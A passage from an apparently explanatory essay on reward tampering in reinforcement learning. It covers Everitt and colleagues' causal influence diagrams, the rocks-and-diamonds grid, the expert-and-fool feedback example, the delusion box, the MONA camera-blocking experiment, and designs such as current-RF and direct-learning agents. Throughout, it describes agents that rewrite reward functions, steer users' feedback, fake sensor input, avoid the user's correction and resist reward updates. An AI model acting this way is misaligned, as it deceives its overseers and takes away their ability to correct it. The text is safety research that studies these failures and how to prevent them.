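Claim 1 of the paper is that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it leads to more reward. The claim is limited to "may" because it rests on the path from $A_1$ through $\Theta^R_2$ to the rewards.

Everitt and colleagues mention one exception, which is when the implemented function already gives the maximum reward in every state, so no change to it can raise the agent's reward. Such a function is of little use to a designer, because it also gives the agent no reason to do the task.

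Tampering also doesn't increase the agent's reward if the episode ends before the agent can reach a parameter tile and fetch the rocks, or if the grid contains no rocks. Without rocks, the corrected function and the function with both parameters at +1 both give a reward of 1 per step. The path through the parameters is still in the diagram, but the agent gains nothing from it once the user has corrected the function.

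As in the example of the system administrator program, a correct reward function does not rule out tampering. The corrected function in the grid ranks every arrangement of rocks and diamonds exactly as the designer would, but the agent can still triple its reward by changing the function. Tampering therefore differs from gaming, which a better function would reduce because a gaming agent collects reward in states that the function scores wrongly.

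### The published grid and a first experiment

The example's accompanying software shows this more directly than the final paper. DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a collection of small test environments, has included a rocks-and-diamonds grid since August 2019. Its parameters start at −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds, the opposite of the starting values in the final paper, so the agent begins with the correct reward function and can only make it worse. The code has no user tile, so it cannot reproduce the agent that avoids correction.

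The larger of its two maps has three rocks and one diamond. An agent that does the task gets a reward of 1 per step once the diamond is in the goal area. If it sets both parameters to +1 and brings in all four objects, it gets 4 per step, while the intended reward is −2. The smaller map has one rock and one diamond, and the same strategy yields 2, while the intended reward is 0.

The software keeps the intended reward as a second score, hidden from the agent. DeepMind notes that designers have no such score in real applications, because only the behaviour they have in mind defines the intended reward. Without that score, a designer would see the observed reward rise from 1 to 4 and might well take this for progress.

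An experiment by Everitt and colleagues shows how misleading the observed reward can be. They trained a standard agent in the rocks-and-diamonds environment and compared it with an agent designed not to tamper. The standard agent quickly discovered that it could get more reward by tampering. It collected more reward than the other agent, even though it did much worse at the diamond task.

The result confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm will find and use the omitted path when the path is short. It is weak evidence of how often agents find such paths elsewhere, because the experimenters built this one into a tiny grid where a few steps are enough. At the time, they thought that agents could not yet hack rewards this way in most environments. But they expected the incentive for tampering to be common, because it affects any algorithm that learns from step-by-step rewards and can predict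 how tampering would change them. That includes algorithms that plan with an explicit model of the environment and those that learn from experience which actions lead to reward.

### When the path runs through the user

Many designers train an agent's reward function on people's reactions to the agent, as in reward modelling, though few would let the agent write to its own reward code. These reactions can be comparisons between two pieces of behaviour, demonstrations, advice or verbal instructions.

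This arrangement is a response to gaming. If the agent scores well without doing the task, the user can give feedback that lowers the score for that behaviour. But the agent may be able to influence the feedback. According to the August 2019 draft, the agent may keep the user from giving feedback while it keeps exploiting a mistake in the reward function, or it may manipulate the user into giving feedback that increases its reward without benefiting the user.

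In that draft, the feedback $D_i$ at step $i$ depends on the user's intended reward function and on the present state, and the reward model $RM$ computes the parameters from all feedback so far:

$$D_i \sim P(\,\cdot \mid \Theta^R_*, S_i), \qquad \Theta^R_i = RM(D_1,\dots,D_i).$$

The path through the feedback is

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2.$$

The tampering path through the state starts with the same arrow as the wanted path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. A designer can remove the direct route from the action to the parameters by putting the reward code on a computer that the agent cannot reach. But the designer cannot remove the arrow from the action to the state, because the agent does its work by changing the state.

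### The expert and the fool

A numerical example in the draft shows how an agent can gain from feedback tampering without changing any code or deceiving anyone. The user wants either rocks or diamonds, with equal probability. An expert always reports the user's preference correctly, and a fool always answers "rock". At each step, the agent can ask one of them or try to gather something. Gathering rocks always succeeds, while gathering diamonds succeeds one time in four. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it gathers the material named in the latest feedback, and 0 otherwise.

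Suppose the user wants diamonds and the expert has reported this at the first step. There are three time steps, so the agent has two actions left. The first reward is always 0. Everitt and colleagues compare two policies.

| Policy | Second reward | Third reward | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for diamonds twice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ask the fool, then gather rocks | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The standard agent prefers to ask the fool, and the user ends up with no diamonds. The reward process has worked as designed, but it relies on the latest feedback, and the agent has chosen the source of that feedback.

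The agent's gain here comes entirely through the path that includes the feedback. If the agent gathered rocks but the latest feedback were still the expert's, it would get a reward of 0 instead of 1. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the feedback.

Longer episodes strengthen the incentive because visiting the fool takes only one step and its effect lasts for the rest of the episode. Under the same rules, in an episode of $n$ steps, looking for diamonds yields $0.25(n-1)$, while asking the fool once and then gathering rocks yields $n-2$. With ten steps, the totals are 2.25 and 8.

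The incentive to change the task is also stronger when the real task is harder and when the agent has longer to benefit from the change. If attempts to gather diamonds succeeded with probability $p$, looking for them twice would yield $2p$ on average, so in three steps the agent would ask the fool only if $p$ were below one half. In ten steps it would do so for any $p$ below 8/9, though the diagram is the same in all these cases.

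### One kind of tampering or two

Everitt and colleagues changed their classification between the draft and the final version of 2021. The table shows where three examples fall in each.

| What the agent does | August 2019 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the program that computes the reward | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering |
| Manipulates the user's feedback, or prevents it | Feedback tampering | Reward function tampering |
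| Glues a picture in front of the camera | RF-input tampering | RF-input tampering |

The final version combines the first two for good reason. Direct edits and misleading feedback both affect the reward through the implemented parameters, and the distribution for $\Theta^R_{t+1}$ covers both. The two are also hard to tell apart. If an agent pressures an engineer into changing a line of the reward code, it acts through a person but changes the program itself, and the final classification avoids having to decide which of the two this is.

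Combining them means that the arrow from the action to the parameters no longer shows how the influence works, which matters to a designer who wants to block it. Write protection would stop an agent from editing the program but would do nothing about the fool. A designer comparing an intended diagram with an actual one should therefore keep the feedback as a separate node, even if both kinds of influence have the same name.

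The example of the fool also shows why the conditions on the agent's behaviour must cover the sources of feedback. A designer who assumed that all feedback would come from the expert might not have stated that assumption as a condition. If so, the reward model treats every answer as equally good, and the agent can choose the one that suits it.

### Influenceable and uninfluenceable learning

An agent that learns its reward function from people inevitably affects what it learns. For example, it learns more by asking a question than by not asking. The difficulty is allowing this while preventing the agent from steering the answer.

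Everitt and colleagues borrow a term for the distinction from "Pitfalls in Learning a Reward Function Online", a 2020 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Laurent Orseau, Jan Leike and Shane Legg. A learning process is uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, and influenceable otherwise.

In the example of the expert and the fool, the probability that the user wants rocks is one half before the agent has heard from anyone. Under the rule that the latest feedback wins, an agent that asks the expert has a one-half probability of learning to gather rocks, while one that asks the fool is certain to learn this. The process is influenceable because the agent's choice of whom to ask changes the expected result.

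If the learning process instead takes into account that the fool always says "rock", the fool's answer is no evidence, and the probability of rocks stays at 0.5. The expert's answer moves it to 1 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. The agent can still decide how much it learns, but on average it cannot push the result towards rocks.

However, two informants can produce the same expected result even if one always teaches the agent the wrong task. For example, a third informant might always name the opposite of what the user wants. If the latest feedback again overrides earlier feedback, then before the agent has heard anything, the probability that asking this informant leads it to gather rocks is one half, the same as for asking the expert.

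In a comment on a post by Armstrong, Ryan Carey guessed that uninfluenceability requires zero effect on the learned reward in each individual case, while riggability, a related notion in the 2020 paper, concerns the average effect. On that reading, the contrarian passes the average test but fails the stricter one. Whether he passes the average test also depends on what the agent already knows. Once the expert has answered "diamond", the agent can be sure that the contrarian will answer "rock", so asking him shifts the expected result.

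*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) compares the two mathematical frameworks. The reward learning framework starts from a learning process that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given the history of the agent's actions and observations. The reward tampering framework splits the observations into states, which the reward function scores, and data, which provide information about which reward function is right. Armstrong shows that the rule for inferring a reward function from the data plays the same part in the reward tampering framework as the learning process does in the reward learning framework.

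The correspondence is informal, but it clarifies what the agent can and cannot access. The agent can observe the states and the data, and it has a fixed rule for drawing conclusions from the data. It has no direct access to the user's intended reward function, which to the agent is another unknown part of the environment. If the process is uninfluenceable, the two causal graphs look even more alike. In both, a quantity that the agent can learn about but cannot affect determines the reward function.

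This analysis assumes that the intended function $\Theta^R_*$ does not change. It has no time index, and no arrow leads to it from any action. The final paper states this assumption explicitly, since it deals with agents that learn a fixed, intended task. If an agent persuaded its user to want rocks, nothing in the fixed-task model would count as wrong, because the feedback, the implemented function and the user's new wishes would all agree. Whether such influence is always tampering depends on whether the user's earlier or later wishes should count.

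## Corrupting the observations that the reward is computed from

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the reward function used the objects' true positions. Few real reward functions can do this. A program that rewards a robot for tidying a room relies on a camera image, and one that rewards a self-driving car for arriving relies on a positioning signal. The agent can then raise its reward by changing the program's input, even if it cannot change the program itself. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination and stops driving.

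### Partial observation

In a partially observed Markov decision process, the agent receives an observation $O_t$ instead of the state $S_t$. The observation depends on the state but may leave out much of it, as a camera image leaves out whatever is behind the camera. A single observation is often too little to act on, so the policy may use the whole history of observations and actions, $\pi(A_t \mid O_1, A_1, \dots, O_t)$.

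Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function has no access to the state either. They add parameters $\Theta^O_t$ for the way in which the features that matter to the task show up in the observation:

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t).$$

The reward function computes $R_t$ from $O_t$, and possibly from earlier observations and actions. For a camera, the parameters $\Theta^O_t$ might represent whether the lens is clear. The next parameters depend on the current ones, the state and the action, so the agent may be able to change them, and a change can last for many steps.

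A designer who treats these parameters as constants expects the agent to earn reward along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. The actual diagram has a second path:

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

The cleaning robot that taped over its lens used a path of this kind. Claim 6 of the reward tampering paper is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function.

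The reward function still scores its input as the designer intended, because the path does not pass through the reward parameters $\Theta^R_2$. Write-protecting the function is therefore no defence. A penalty for tampering would remain in the function, whereas it might not if the agent replaced the function. But the function can apply the penalty only if its inputs show the tampering.

Observation corruption is also harder to test for. An engineer can feed a reward program any string of bits and look at the result. But the function from the world to the camera image takes a state of the world as its input, and nobody can set up arbitrary states of the world to see what the camera would record.

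### Which changes count as corruption

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers with the input if and only if it changes the relationship between the task-relevant features and the reward function's observations beyond its intended range of variation.

Suppose an agent places a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. This changes the relation between the image and the diamonds in the goal area, which Everitt and colleagues loosely define by what would happen to the input if someone intervened on a task-relevant feature one step earlier. Moving a diamond into the goal area by hand would change the image if the view were clear, but it doesn't when the picture is in the way. The camera's relation to the full state hasn't changed, because the picture is part of that state and the camera still records whatever is in front of it. A definition based on the full state would therefore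 miss an obvious case of tampering.

Turning the camera away would also be tampering by that test alone, because an agent facing a wall doesn't see the diamond arrive. But an agent with a camera on its head has to turn the camera to do its work. The definition therefore allows some variation, and the designer has to decide how much.

How a behaviour is classified can depend on what the designer allowed or assumed. For example, a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner might point its sensors at the clean parts of a room. The robot is gaming a reward function that rewards not seeing dirt if its designer allowed the sensors to point anywhere, but the same behaviour is observation corruption if the designer assumed that the sensors would sweep the whole floor.

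It also complicates the comparison of diagrams. A designer who expects the agent to turn its head already has an arrow from the action to $\Theta^O$ in the intended diagram, so the path to the reward is in both diagrams and the comparison doesn't mark it. If the direction of the camera and the condition of its lens had separate nodes, the comparison would mark the arrow from the action to the lens, because only the actual diagram would contain it.

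Sometimes the observer is a person. In a post on reward hacking and causal models, Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe a rater who approves a credible-sounding summary that leaves out key points. This is close to feedback tampering because the summary gives the rater a false picture of the work, and the resulting rating may then train the reward function. A designer who wants to know where to intervene should draw what the rater sees and what the rater reports as separate nodes.

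### The grid with fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with another version of their grid, in which the agent sees only four tiles, up and to the right of its position. The reward function uses the same view, and the reward at each step is the number of diamonds the latest view shows in the goal area. The grid contains one real diamond and one rock.

Two special tiles let the agent alter its view. Each visit to the first adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible tiles, and each visit to the second adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to part of the camera lens. The fakes move with the agent, so a fake diamond added while the agent is in one corner will appear in the goal area once the agent looks there. An attempt to add a fifth fake removes them all.

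The agent gets the most reward by visiting the diamond tile until all four positions show a diamond, then going to the goal area. The table covers the case where all four visible tiles lie in the goal area and the agent has had time to get there.

| What the agent does | Real diamonds in the goal area | Diamonds the function counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the diamond into the goal area | 1 | 1 |
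| Visits the diamond tile four times | 0 | 4 |
| Visits the diamond tile five times | 0 | 0 |

With four fakes in place, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $\Theta^O$. If it stood in the same spot with a view as clear as it would have been without the visits, the count would drop from 4 to 0. It has no incentive to control the real diamond, since every visible tile already shows one. The diagram still contains the path through the state, but the agent can gain nothing more from it.

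As with the parameter tiles in the earlier grid, tampering is worthwhile only if enough steps remain afterwards. Fake rocks never increase the reward, because the reward function counts only diamonds.

### The delusion box

The fake diamonds are a small version of an older thought experiment. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), gave an agent complete control over its own inputs. They called any mechanism that allows this a delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At each step, the agent chooses an action for the inner environment and also a program $d$ for the box to run. If the inner environment produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

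$$o_t = d(o^e_t).$$

At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to think the box probably does.

They ask which agents would use the box. The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical ideal learner that no computer could run, and they differ in what they try to maximise. A few lines of algebra give the answer for the reinforcement learning agent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but the agent does not use it.

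- If the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1, it expects more than $P \cdot 1$.
- If it does not, it expects less than $P\bar r + (1-P)\cdot 1 = 1 - P(1-\bar r)$, even on the generous assumption that a world without a box pays the maximum.

The first bound exceeds the second when $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$, so the agent uses the box by the time $P$ passes this threshold. If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. If it yields 0.9, the agent may wait until it is about 91% sure that the box exists.

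Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. One wants its observations to satisfy a goal, and programs the box to produce the shortest sequence that does so. Another wants to predict its observations correctly, and programs the box to output something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has a reason not to use the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau offer arguments for these conclusions, and proofs only where they could give them.

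The goal-seeking agent most closely matches Everitt and colleagues' model, because it falsifies its observations without changing the function that scores them. The reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can use the delusion box to overwrite the reward directly.

### Shared and separate sensors

An agent loses more by deceiving its reward function when the reward is computed from its observations. Ring and Orseau note that the reinforcement learning agent can replace the reward and still receive true information about the world. The goal-seeking agent has to replace the observations themselves, so it loses the information it would otherwise use to find its way.

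In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, the agent and the reward function share the observation $O_t$. This observation has an arrow to the present reward and also affects the next reward through the path $O_t \to A_t \to R_{t+1}$, because the agent uses it to choose its next action. Corrupting $O_t$ may therefore raise the present reward but lead to worse actions later. If the reward function has its own sensor, that sensor's output has no arrow into the action, so the agent can corrupt it without losing information, and the net incentive to tamper is stronger.

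Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step for honest work and 4 per step for faking its observations, but shuts down permanently if it goes ten steps without finding a charger.

| Strategy over 100 steps | One shared camera | Separate camera for navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 100 | 100 |
| Permanently faked view | 40 | 400 |

With a shared camera, the agent earns less by always faking its view than by never faking it. But it could fake the view for eight steps out of every ten and clear it for the other two to find the charger, which would earn at least 320. So even with a shared sensor, the agent has no reason to keep its view accurate except when it needs to see.

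Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion about agents that can die. In the second half of their paper, the environment can rewrite an agent's code, so an agent that ignores the world may come to harm. They expect that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, for instance by hiding or eliminating threats, and then use the delusion box. The agent would need accurate information until then, which would delay the delusion and might make the agent more dangerous in the meantime.

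### Blocking the camera

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained agent would disable a sensor that the designers relied on, and whether a different training method would prevent it. Their environment, Camera Dropbox, is based on a toy model by Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row watches the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in or after 50 steps, whichever comes first.

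The designers want one box in the hole. They keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each additional box. But the agent can push a box into the camera's line of sight and then get both boxes into the hole. The step counts in this table are invented.

| Strategy | Reward the agent receives | Designers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Push one box in, 10 steps | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
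| Block the camera and push both in, 25 steps | 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 | 1 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

The box in front of the camera works like the picture in the earlier example, because the camera still records what is in front of it but no longer shows what happens at the hole. The path to the reward is longer than in the model of Everitt and colleagues, since the camera determines whether the episode continues rather than the reward for a box. Blocking the camera lets the agent earn a second reward. The agent loses no information by doing so, because its own view of the grid is separate from the camera.

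MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent chooses each action for the sum of all the rewards that follow. A MONA agent chooses it for the immediate reward $r^I$ plus an approval reward $r^A$, an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big].$$

In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues simulated the overseer. They computed a policy that is optimal for the designers' score and used the value of the next state under that policy as the approval. Suppose the agent is ten steps from finishing the intended task. A step in the right direction leaves nine steps, so the approval is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. A step towards blocking the camera might leave eleven, so the approval would be 0.89. Both steps carry the same 0.01 penalty, so the agent takes the step towards finishing the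 task. The comparison does not include the additional reward of 1 that the second box would bring later.

With exact calculation of the best policy, the agent with a one-step horizon did not block the camera, while agents with long horizons did. Farquhar and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained neural networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged over ten trials of each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates at the end of training:

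| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath took these figures from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they do not amount to an independent replication.

Farquhar and colleagues also started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, to test whether MONA had succeeded only because the agent never tried blocking it. With MONA, the agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended task in about as many steps as it had needed from scratch. MONA had therefore changed what the agent gained from blocking the camera, not just which actions it explored.

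The MONA paper explains the result with causal influence diagrams. The diagram for an ordinary agent has a path from each action through all later states to all later rewards, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on each of them. In the MONA diagram, the only utility nodes for an action are its own immediate reward and approval. Blocking the camera still leads to a second payment in the environment, but the objective for the blocking action no longer includes that payment. Approval is still a utility node, so the agent may still gain by misleading the overseer.

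The accuracy of the overseer's approval also matters. In the example above, the good and bad steps differ by only 0.02, so a little noise in the overseer's estimate can reverse their order. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, which also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large noise, though, they found some horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking it. Longer horizons were safe in a variant where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera. But a designer who has not foreseen the trick cannot know how many steps it takes, or therefore which horizon is safe.

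The experiment was favourable to MONA because the simulated overseer knew exactly what the designers wanted and because no box started at the edge of the grid, so the camera always had a clear view at the beginning. If a box already blocked the camera, pushing in a second box would give a reward of 1 immediately, so even an agent with a one-step horizon would have an incentive to do it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short-sighted agent could create such a situation by accident and then exploit it.

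Heath has begun to replace the perfect overseer with one that learns from examples. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, since that run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into the hole is unlikely to have learned to block the camera first, so the lack of tampering in this run is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

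## Repairs that keep the omitted path out of the agent's objective

Adding an omitted path to the diagram does not change the agent. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the standard agent sets both reward parameters to +1 whether or not its designer has drawn an arrow from the action to the parameters. The designer can try to block the path in the environment, for example by encrypting the reward function. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. They propose changing what the agent maximises so that it gains nothing by using the path.

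Each repair has its own diagram, whose arrows show what the agent takes into account when it chooses an action. These arrows may differ from those in the environment. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) uses influence diagrams in this way and notes that the causal structure a learning algorithm optimises may differ from the true one.

### Scoring the future with the present reward function

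Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet the problem of reward function tampering, when he designed agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent score every predicted future state with the reward function it has now. At time $k$, the agent maximises the sum of

$$R^k_t = R(S_t;\Theta^R_k)$$

over future times $t$, whereas a standard agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta^R_t)$. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation. The agent needs query access to the reward function, which means that it can ask for the score of an imagined state as well as receive rewards for actual ones.

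The change removes the path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$ from the agent's objective. The current parameters $\Theta^R_1$ now have an arrow to every reward, and the later parameters have no arrows to any reward. The agent would gain if $\Theta^R_1$ were different, but it cannot change $\Theta^R_1$ because those parameters come before its first action.

In the grid, the initial function rewards rocks and penalises the diamond. The standard agent ends with all three objects in the goal area, which this function scores at 2 − 1 = 1. The two rocks alone would score 2.

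However, the agent's objective changes whenever the reward function does. If the user corrects the function after the agent has pushed two rocks into the goal area, the agent will start pushing them out again. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs for handling this time inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent takes into account that it will choose later actions using a later reward function, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all its actions using the present one.

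### Protecting the reward function or ignoring changes to it

Because the considering agent's objective may change from step to step, its diagram treats the decision-maker at each step as a separate agent, marked by a superscript. It contains the path

$$A^1_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to A^2_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3.$$

The agent at time 1 can influence the next reward function, which determines the next action and so the state that the agent at time 1 cares about. The ignoring agent's diagram lacks this path because that agent assumes its current reward function will also determine the next action.

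The table shows what happens in the grid if the parameters change before the agent has moved anything. Both score columns give the score per step under the initial function once the objects are in place.

| Rock and diamond parameters | What the agent then gathers | Score the considering agent expects | Score the ignoring agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 (unchanged) | Two rocks | 2 | 2 |
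| +1 and +1 | All three objects | 1 | 2 |
| −1 and −1 | Nothing | 0 | 2 |
| −1 and +1 (after the user's correction) | The diamond | −1 | 2 |

The considering agent does best if its reward function doesn't change, so it avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. According to Claim 2 of the reward tampering paper, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its implemented reward function is to preserve it, under three assumptions. Preserving the function here means keeping later actions optimal under the current one, so the agent has no reason to resist a change that only doubles every reward.

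This agent has stopped one kind of tampering but still avoids the user, which is also tampering because it breaks the designer's conditions. Trained agents can strongly resist updates. In a fruit-gathering experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a standard agent rejected a change to its reward function about 95% of the time, while an agent with a goal constructed to accept updates accepted the change 98% of the time.

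The ignoring agent expects a score of 2 whatever happens to the parameters, so it has no reason to change or protect them. Given two of the three assumptions, it has no instrumental goal to influence the implemented function (Claim 3). In the grid, it gathers the diamond as intended, without avoiding the user or visiting the parameter tiles.

That result depends partly on the layout. The user's tile is directly below the agent's starting position, and a wall blocks the way to the right, so an agent setting out for the rocks walks over the user and receives the correction. The ignoring agent accepts a correction it receives this way but has no reason to seek one, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would gather rocks without making the detour.

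The ignoring agent also does nothing to guard against accidents. If the shortest route to a diamond crossed the rock parameter, the agent would not go around it. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice between the designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

### Training agents of this kind

Everitt and colleagues trained the non-tampering agent in their rocks-and-diamonds experiment with two value functions, one predicting the number of rocks in the goal area and the other the number of diamonds. The current reward parameters determined which of the two the agent maximised. It began by maximising diamonds, and would have switched to rocks if it had accidentally pushed the reward word.

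Some common algorithms already ignore certain changes to their future behaviour. Langlois and Everitt studied environments in which something alters the agent's actions, such as a supervisor who interrupts it. Q-learning estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, while Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes. Suppose a supervisor always stops a robot at a certain door. The best next action at the door is still to go through it, so Q-learning values the route as if the supervisor were absent. Sarsa's estimate includes the interruption, so a robot trained with Sarsa may learn to avoid the supervisor.

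Langlois and Everitt prove that the policy Q-learning is designed to learn is optimal in a version of the environment without the modifications. However, such an agent also fails to avoid damaging itself, because it chooses actions as if a broken arm would still work. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) draws the same contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa for an agent whose policy changes partway through. Sarsa needs a corrective reward to learn values as if the old policy had continued, and Q-learning does not.

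Q-learning alone does not prevent reward tampering. An ordinary Q-learner trains on the rewards it receives, so the path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$ remains in its objective. To remove that path, it would also have to score later states with the current reward function.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a related idea in seven environments. The agent learns to estimate how much reward a policy will earn. When an experience's reward differs from the agent's prediction, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with that experience and one without. It scores both resulting policies with its current estimate and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

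One environment is a rocks-and-diamonds grid with a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The agent first trained in a version without the switch. In the version with the switch, ordinary agents learned to exploit the false reward, while the filtering agent did about as well at the diamond task as an agent trained on the true reward.

How well the filter works depends on the estimate it uses. In another of the environments, an agent without pretraining behaved like an ordinary agent. Opryshko and colleagues also expect the filter to fail if the estimate already assigns high value to the wrong behaviour, such as collecting boosts in CoastRunners, and they warn that a bad initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. The considering agent has the same weakness when it protects a function that rewards rocks. A simpler method, which froze the reward model after pretraining,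 matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The experiment therefore supports judging by present values more clearly than it supports this filter.

### Three arrows assumed absent

The claims about current-RF agents also depend on other arrows being absent. Everitt and colleagues state these absences as three assumptions, which they say would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling.

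| Assumption | Arrow assumed absent | What can go wrong if the arrow exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The implemented reward function is private | From the implemented function $\Theta^R_t$ to a state | The agent changes the function to convince others that it will cooperate |
| 2. Reward functions are uninformative about how states change | From the intended function $\Theta^R_*$ to a state | A considering agent changes the function because the user's reaction may reveal something useful about the environment |
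| 3. Reward functions are state-based | From $\Theta^R_k$ to $R^t_k$, the score that the function of time $t$ gives at time $k$ | The agent changes the function because its present function rewards the change |

Claim 2, about the considering agent, requires all three assumptions. Claim 3 requires only Assumptions 1 and 3, because the ignoring agent plans as if it would never observe later reward functions and so cannot expect to learn from them.

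Assumption 1 would fail if, for example, a warehouse robot opened a store of ten diamonds only to agents whose reward function penalises theft. An ignoring agent would expect to edit its function, get the door open and still take the diamonds, because it wrongly assumes that its present function will keep determining its actions. After the edit, the new function would determine them, and the agent might leave the diamonds where they were. But its mistaken forecast would already have given it a reason to tamper.

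Assumption 3 fails if, for example, a programmer adds a bonus of 5 for every state in which the reward program is the latest version. Both kinds of agent would then have a reason to install new versions. *Corrigibility Transformation* discusses a related difficulty, which is that the definition becomes circular if the state includes the reward function and the reward function takes the state as input. One proposed solution is for the reward function to take its physical form as input instead. This removes the circularity, but Assumption 3 could still fail because the function could reward changes to that physical form.

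### Learning the intended reward directly

A considering agent may resist a correction that it foresees, and an ignoring agent does not plan for one at all. An agent that treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact about the world can plan for corrections without resisting them. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is an example. The agent values a predicted state at

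$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(S_i;\Theta^R_*) \mid \text{states, actions and user data}\big],$$

the average of its possible intended rewards, weighted by how likely the evidence makes each of them.

The diagram has no implemented reward function. The rewards depend on the states and on $\Theta^R_*$, which no action can influence. The user's data $D_t$ is evidence about $\Theta^R_*$ but has no arrow to any reward. The agent can gain from the data only through its own later actions, for example along the path

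$$A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

Under Claim 4, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for the data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. The claim requires counterparts of the three assumptions: the data must not affect the states directly, the intended function must not affect the states, and the rewards must not depend on the data.

In the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers the diamond. If the grid also had a source of feedback that the agent knew was unreliable, the agent would not change its estimate in response to that feedback. In the example of the expert and the fool, such an agent keeps looking for diamonds after the expert has named them.

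But the designer has to supply that knowledge by specifying a likelihood, the probability of each possible answer given each possible intention. The agent never observes the intended rewards, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to them.

A wrong likelihood can bring back the original failure. Suppose the designer believes that the expert and the fool are each right nine times out of ten, independently of each other. The expert says "diamond" and leaves, so the agent is 90% sure that the user wants diamonds. As before, attempts to gather diamonds succeed one time in four, and attempts to gather rocks always succeed. With ten actions left, looking for diamonds has an expected value of 10 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 2.25. Asking the fool first and acting on the answer seems better, with an expected value of about 2.63 from the remaining nine actions. The agent asks only to gain information,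 but the fool always says "rock", and the false likelihood makes the agent treat this answer as evidence. Its confidence in diamonds drops to 50%, and it turns to rocks, which now appear to be worth 0.5 per attempt against 0.125 for diamonds.

Even useful information can create a bad incentive. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences. They also point out that a programming mistake can turn a direct learner into an ignoring agent. This happens if the agent forms a best guess of the intended function from the data so far and scores every imagined future with that guess. A direct learner has to account for what it would learn in each imagined future.

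### Asking what the reward function would have been

A counterfactual-RF agent avoids the need to specify how reliable each source of feedback is. The designer chooses a safe policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, which should have little influence on the user's feedback. The agent then estimates which reward function $\tilde\Theta^R_t$ the user would have produced if the agent had followed that policy, and scores the actual states with it:

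$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta^R_t).$$

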